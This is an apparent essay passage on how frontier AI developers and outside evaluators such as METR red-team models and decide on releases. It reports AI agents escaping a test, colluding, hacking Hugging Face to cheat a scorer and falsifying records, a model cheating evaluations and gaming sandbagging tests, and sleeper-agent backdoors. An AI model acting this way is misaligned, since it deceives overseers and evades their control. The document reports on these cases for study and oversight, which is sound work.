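A frontier AI developer usually has several groups doing red-team work. Some look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide help it is supposed to refuse. Others measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Alignment researchers look for signs that a model would deceive its users or sabotage its work, and security staff attack the company's computers.

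Capability tests affect a release through thresholds. The developer decides in advance what level of capability would be dangerous and what safeguards a model at that level would need. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development.

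A model can appear to fall below a threshold because the testers did not try hard enough. In an October 2024 review of its first year of such tests, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the testers keep the best. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a patient attacker would make all ten attempts. Anthropic still thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

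The tests have also become harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Who makes and challenges these assessments matters more when they depend on judgment.

### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Most of these groups attack models. Anthropic also has a team that critiques the company's own evidence. Evan Hubinger announced it in January 2024, in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, and said its job was to red-team the company's alignment techniques and evaluations and show how they could fail.

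For the team's first paper, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The paper shows that a model can look safe after safety training and still be dangerous. It does not show that such behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

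Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has also had a role in release decisions. According to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the Frontier Red Team wrote the report on dangerous capabilities and the Alignment Stress-Testing team commented on it. The chief executive and another senior official then decided what safeguards the model needed. The stress-testing team had access and a short reporting line, but only advisory authority.

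*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tested its own testers. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could talk to the model but could not examine its internal workings or training data. Four teams are too few to measure how much such access helps, but the exercise shows that planting a flaw is a practical way to check a red team.

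Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes plans for more tests of this kind. It also sets a goal that is unusually specific for a red team. The staff who look for jailbreaks are to become better at finding them than all the participants combined in the company's bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report.

### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for gaps in its evidence and methods. The report and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any development or release that depends on it.

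The two normally approve the report before it and the comments go to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the board's members. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the company's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve release decisions, so he can apparently block one by refusing. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between him and the chief executive. He may also be close to the work he judges. The October 2024 announcement *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, to the job, replacing another co-founder, the chief technology officer. A founder is hard to ignore, but a head of research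 has a much larger stake in a new model than NASA's technical authorities have in a launch.

A critic inside Anthropic also has a weaker rule to appeal to than before. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. It dropped that approach in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That reasoning may well be right. Anthropic can still pause, and it promises to delay in some circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk. But someone who wants to stop a model may now have to win an argument about whether the benefits justify the risks, when previously they could point to a missing safeguard.

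At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs but cannot delay a release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee and the full board had the authority to delay a release.

OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, has had repeated changes of leadership. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one head of preparedness was reassigned in 2024, that one of the two executives who took over left the company, and that the other moved to recruiting, so the job had no permanent holder at the end of 2025. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and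 says the team still exists.

According to Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decision after reviewing a separate set of safety tests run by evaluators from outside the team that built the model. The evaluators gave the builders the general findings but kept the test prompts secret, which avoids the problem of the leaked answers at the Y-12 nuclear plant. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, similar councils approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability.

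| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who challenges the safety case | Internal reviewers, including the Alignment Stress-Testing team in 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Separate evaluators and safety councils |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Responsibility and Safety Council |
| Role of the board | Usually informed afterwards, with the trust; both must approve if marginal risk is central | A committee oversees decisions; with the full board, it can delay a release | None given in the model card |
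| Can anyone below the chief executive stop a release? | Apparently the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not under the framework | The council, on paper |

None of the three gives testers the power to stop a release. Google DeepMind's formal arrangement looks the strongest because a council below the chief executive decides. But company executives sit on the council, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever refused a model those executives wanted to release.

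### Releases that internal findings changed

Internal findings have changed how developers release models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these safeguards, although Anthropic had not established that it was.

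In August 2026, after internal evaluations of its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" ability in cyberattacks. It slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes further delays. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI has since released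 Astra models.

The Astra finding had an advantage over the FAA Red Team's findings. OpenAI had written down beforehand what a Critical result would require, so nobody had to invent a response. Nobody had to prove that an attack would happen either, because "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the precautions, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue.

But a serious accident had just made the danger obvious. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but it cites the break-in as one of the two developments that made it more cautious. Yang's *OpenAI Continues to Pause Frontier Model Training*, a Chinese news report, reports chief executive Sam Altman as saying that no single event was decisive and that a series of research observations had shown "misalignment"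 of varying degrees. It is impossible to say how much OpenAI would have slowed down for the test results alone.

The accident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's testing of its own models. Yang reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but had not used them in this test because it had underestimated the model. Researchers took about a week to discover the break-in.

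OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff therefore have to prove that it is safe to continue, the reverse of the night before Challenger's launch, when engineers had to prove that the boosters weren't ready.

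This rule gives people well below the chief executive a clearer power to stop a training run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release. It may be hard to maintain, because the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and the people who receive an alert include researchers who may want the run to continue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI is revising its framework, so the company could still strengthen or weaken the rule.

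In an earlier case, in April 2025, OpenAI overrode its testers. Some expert testers said the behaviour of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because automated tests and trials with users looked good. The update flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch. The testers had noticed a real problem, but OpenAI had no threshold for flattery, and the testers had only an impression to set against favourable test results.

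### Red teaming as the last step

Company documents describe how testing is supposed to work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to red teaming of generative AI, including employees of technology companies, contractors and university researchers. They found the first participants through professional and social networks and asked them to recommend others. They used the first two interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

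Red teaming often began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release. Fixing a serious flaw was then expensive and delayed the product, so managers had a reason to want the software to pass. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid "a lot of potential trouble later on".

Another contractor's team tested weather prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors that supplied its data. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw. The leaders liked some of the team's earlier work, fake disaster reports with entertaining touches, and thought they could use it to promote the product. When they understood that the flaw lay in the system's architecture, they were furious and ordered the team to stop.

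The red teams also tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some had little freedom to choose their tests. A red teamer at a social media company was responsible for only part of a set list of words, and checked whether the company's AI system would use them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company only wanted to avoid having the worst record on AI safety, and would "aim to be the second least" compliant.

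The study shows how a late test can create pressure to soften the result, but not how common this is at frontier developers. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and many worked on ordinary products such as shopping or fashion apps. Ren and colleagues heard only the red teamers' side of each dispute. Still, the pressure comes from deadlines and money already spent, and frontier developers have many deadlines and spend heavily.

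Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, while changes are still easy to make, and Zenko gives much the same advice. But one of Ren and colleagues' participants pointed out that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the flaws that this training suggests, and become less creative. A developer could use one team that works with the builders from the start and another that sees the model only later.

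### The dismissals of October 2026

Participants in Ren and colleagues' study described hints and angry managers. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The three researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. The first two are supposed to make sure safety concerns reach the people who decide on a release. The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

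OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

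The two accounts contradict each other on whether the researchers mishandled sensitive information, and either could be true. Someone whose job is to talk to an outside investigator can still share something they should not, and a company with valuable secrets has to be able to enforce its rules. But a company could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish employees for candour it finds inconvenient. An outsider would need the messages, the exact rule, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material to tell which happened, and none of this is public.

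Whoever is right, there is a chilling effect because OpenAI hasn't explained what the researchers did wrong. Colleagues who work with outside evaluators cannot tell which message might get them fired. Their safest course is to share less, and an evaluator will rarely know what it didn't receive. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing the rule and naming someone who can clear material before staff send it. This would protect employees who got clearance and leave no excuse for bypassing it.

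### Resignations and unreleased models

Other safety staff left by choice. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger, who by then led alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

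A resignation can draw public attention to a warning that managers have ignored, but it also removes a sincere dissenter from the company, where dissent is most useful. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks the benefit outweighs the loss, and in October he urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He may be right about people whose objections change nothing. But if most of the sceptics leave, the developers will have to rely on assigned critics, who were less effective than sincere ones in Nemeth's experiments.

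Many of those who stayed seem to be worried too. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" is imprecise, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter.

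OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic is right about internal models, and this limits what all the release procedures can achieve. A company that withholds a model may still use it for its own research, where the model could have access to valuable systems and few outsiders would see what it did.

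Anthropic's policy covers some of this internal use, but partly after the fact. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. Its next Risk Report must also discuss whether any decision to use such a model between reports still looks reasonable. A red team can prevent a dangerous internal deployment only if it has a say before the deployment begins.

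### What California's law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some legal protection to staff who cannot get their company to listen. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, or from using contracts or policies to stop them from reporting it. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most red team members.

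The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to a manager or colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

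The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief their directors every quarter. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The law protects reporting a finding and getting it to someone senior. It doesn't oblige anyone to act on the finding, and it doesn't let the employee stop a release. A red teamer's moderate worry about weak tests may also fall short of the law's threshold, although that is when the matter would be easiest to raise.

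Anthropic's rules go further in some respects. Staff can report a possible breach of its safety policy without showing that the breach endangers the public, and can choose someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer to receive the report. If the report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. But it set these rules itself and can change them.

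SB 53 would probably not have settled the dispute at OpenAI. METR, a private organisation, is not among the recipients the law lists, so an employee who tells it about a danger has no clear protection under the law. A developer can close this gap by agreeing in writing what its staff may tell an evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing assessors from METR and three other organisations inside the company, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for the assessors' discussions with employees and for resolving disputes.

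## Outside evaluators of AI models

Outside evaluators test an AI developer's models or check its safety claims without belonging to the company. They start with more independence than an internal red team because the developer cannot fire them, as it can its own safety researchers, but they usually have less access. Few laws oblige a developer to show them an unreleased model or answer their questions, so they mostly see what the developer agrees to show them.

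### Who tests models from outside

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge customers for processing.

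Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model would deceive people or hide its abilities. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's tests of deliberate underperformance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 tried to game the test but often misjudged what Apollo was measuring. Developers commonly publish Apollo's results in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are publicly funded government bodies, which makes them financially independent of the developers. But they have mostly relied on voluntary agreements to get access to unreleased models. Their access can also differ between companies. When the UK institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full reasoning of three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

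Developers also hire specialists. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings about the Hugging Face break-in and help identify improvements, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Finally, independent researchers test models that anyone can use, without asking for special access.

| Evaluator | Who usually pays | Who chooses the questions | Who controls publication |
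|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist organisations | Donors in METR's case; others may also charge developers | The evaluator, within a scope agreed with the developer | Shared, on terms that vary by project |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | The institute, subject to confidentiality |
| Contracted experts | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer |
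| Unpaid researchers | Themselves, a university or a grant | The researcher | The researcher, who may risk losing an account |

Unpaid researchers have the most freedom and can publish an embarrassing result the day they find it. But they have the least access, and the model is already on sale by the time they find a problem.

### What an evaluator needs to see

Access has several parts, and a developer can be generous with one and strict with another. The first is which version of the model the evaluator can test. On 9 November 2026, METR (2026) published observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that dated from 23 September. METR elsewhere calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". If Anthropic kept training the model during those seven weeks, the results may understate what the released version could do.

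Testers also need time to learn how to get a model's best performance. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. It warned that it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR as one of the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. This is true, but a customer could easily think METR had checked much more than it did.

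A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so evaluators need a version without safeguards. Reading the model's written reasoning can also help them tell whether it solved a problem or found a way around it. In June, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning (METR, 2026).

Even this did not produce a usable measurement. METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Depending on how METR treated the cheating, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270. METR considered none of the figures reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

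To answer some questions, evaluators need access to a company's staff and records as well as its model. For example, they cannot find out how much AI is already speeding up the company's research just by giving the model tasks. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied primarily on background information and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It supplemented this evidence with its own tests.

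Evaluators can learn a lot in a short time this way, but the company being assessed produces much of the evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith. METR said its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and Anthropic's use of AI.

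METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

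Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see the conclusion and know that they cannot check most of the reasons for it.

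The access still revealed information that outsiders could not have found themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

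Anthropic's public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it made the company look more certain than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. METR also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The table compares this assessment with two of the tests of individual models.

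| | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Final version, a version without safeguards, and raw reasoning | Ten business days, with visible reasoning | Some, but not unrestricted access to unreleased models |
| Staff and records | Answers to a questionnaire | Questionnaire, one interview and 212 benchmark scores | About 15 interviews and extensive internal data |
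| Developer's power over the text | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it | Anthropic could edit it; METR signed off on the result | Anthropic could redact it; METR could disclose this |
| Main limit | Cheating made the time horizon unreliable | Preliminary, and mainly based on information from others | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

OpenAI gave METR excellent access to a model but kept the strongest control over what METR published. Anthropic let METR see far more of the company, then withheld much of the evidence from everyone else. Readers can't learn about these differences from an evaluator's description of itself as "independent", so METR now helps them by putting a note on independence or a summary of redactions at the top of such reports.

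### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. On 26 August the two groups published a 91-page analysis, and OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

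METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days in total at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added one about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. Several important subjects were out of scope:

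- earlier misconduct by agents during training, which OpenAI traced back to May
- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes were any good

OpenAI gave METR more access as the investigation went on. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. By the third visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

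OpenAI had supplied all the data, so METR needed to check whether much was missing. The investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other evaluators could copy this simple check, because it uses one set of a company's records to test whether another is complete.

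The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with one another. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how an automated system scored their tests so that they could cheat, and many recognised that they were going beyond their assigned tasks. About 7% of the transcripts contained records falsified by agents, though the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

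The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. The shutdown was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would behave the same way under different conditions. The team could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them directly, and METR could not rule out that some agents had hidden evidence of their actions well enough to avoid detection.

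Another problem was that many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that it had lied, but was not confident of catching it if it had. Having another company's model read a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to allow it.

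OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except a description of the scope and terms. The team's private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

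One reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the team back. That reader asked for the kind of access that accident investigators have after a plane crash.

The second critic is right to criticize the scope but otherwise goes a little too far. METR wrote the report, chose its methods, persuaded OpenAI to supply better data and published unflattering conclusions about the company. But an accident investigation should establish why the accident happened and whether the repairs will prevent another, and the agreement excluded most of the first question and all of the second.

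In July METR had urged companies to go further and have serious incidents investigated to find the motives behind an agent's behaviour and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI later gave outside evaluators access to one part of its defences, the system that monitors its internal agents. METR announced in October that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking that system and had found several new weaknesses.

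### Pressures on a small field

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access even when they refuse developers' money. METR acknowledged the effects of this dependence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot study examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

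The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the final report. But any company could have left the study without METR disclosing it. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

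The option to leave silently is the most worrying of these terms. A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to leave, so the companies that remain may look better than the industry as a whole, and readers cannot tell that any have left. METR allowed silent withdrawal to get a new kind of study started, and it says future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure. Publishing the list of participants before the work begins would be a simple improvement.

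Staff movement between evaluators and developers is harder to control. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to pay to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, because judging a developer's safety arguments requires knowing how its models are trained. An evaluator who may later want a job at a developer has some reason to be agreeable. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they had assessed would help, but it would make them harder to recruit.

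Confidentiality limits who can check an evaluator's work. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Developers would be unlikely to share their models without these restrictions, but colleagues who might spot an error may not know that the project exists. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October may also make developers' employees less open with evaluators.

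The terms of outside evaluation used to be worse. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It did its early work on them under a non-disclosure agreement that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and the developers had made no formal commitment to use the results when deciding whether to release the models.

Outside evaluators now often assess the same developer repeatedly. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least ten tests, reviews or assessments of Anthropic and its models. A reviewer who has read several of a developer's risk reports will notice changes in its arguments that a newcomer would miss. But factory audit teams recorded slightly fewer violations when they included a returning member, and METR's staff may similarly become used to Anthropic's way of thinking about risk.

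Compared with the reforms in Gujarat, METR's safeguards seem strong on funding but weak on assignment and checking. Donors fund METR, much as a central pool paid Gujarat's pollution auditors, so no developer can cut METR's salaries. But nobody assigns evaluators to developers at random, and no second team regularly repeats a sample of METR's work. A government institute could repeat a sample using the same model and internal records, though the UK institute is one of METR's funders.

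### New rules on outside evaluation

The European Union has gone furthest in turning access into an obligation. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets out how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any.

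The second exception may matter a good deal in a field this small. A company that uses it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable, but the company makes that judgment itself.

For testing after release, the code also requires signatories to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. METR has had to negotiate for several of these. The code includes much less about interviewing staff or reading internal records, where METR found the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates.

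Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies cannot drop a required audit when it becomes inconvenient. But an audit can confirm that a company followed its safety policy without showing that the policy was strict enough. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, the strictest auditors may also get the least work, as happened in Gujarat.

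The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft had one Republican backer in early December, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Resident evaluators could see how a company uses a model before release, when outsiders know nothing about it, and the company could not exclude them from later evaluations. They might still grow close to the people they work beside every day, but rotating them between companies would reduce that risk.

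Some campaigners want Congress to build on METR's pilot. The advocacy post *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* presents the pilot as a model for what the law should require, praising its access to internal information and the companies' lack of approval rights. A legal requirement would also prevent companies from withdrawing silently, which was the pilot's most obvious weakness. Congress would have to decide who settles disputes over redactions. An official who could read the disputed passages would be better placed to settle them than either the evaluator or the developer.

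Researchers who have no agreement with a developer risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, because many developers' terms of service forbid the sort of probing that finds dangerous flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. It also proposed protecting researchers from account suspensions, with someone other than the company helping to decide who qualifies.

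The European code includes a version of this protection. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings, if the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately misusing users' private data. A company can ask for a delay in publication to fix a flaw first, but normally for no more than 30 business days. This gives the company much less power over publication than OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

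## Red teaming used to justify an AI release

When a developer releases a model, it can cite the tests done on it, no matter who ran them. A long list of tests reassures customers, investors and regulators even if no one at the company would have acted on a bad result.

A red-team exercise serves as legitimation when an organisation uses it to support a decision that no realistic result of the exercise would have changed. The decision includes when to release a model, who may use it and with what safeguards, so an exercise that could have changed any of these was more than legitimation. Legitimation doesn't require bad faith. The CIA, for example, may have acted in good faith in its one-day review of Iraq's aluminium tubes. A decision can also be right even if the exercise served only to legitimise it.

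### What a test is worth to a decision

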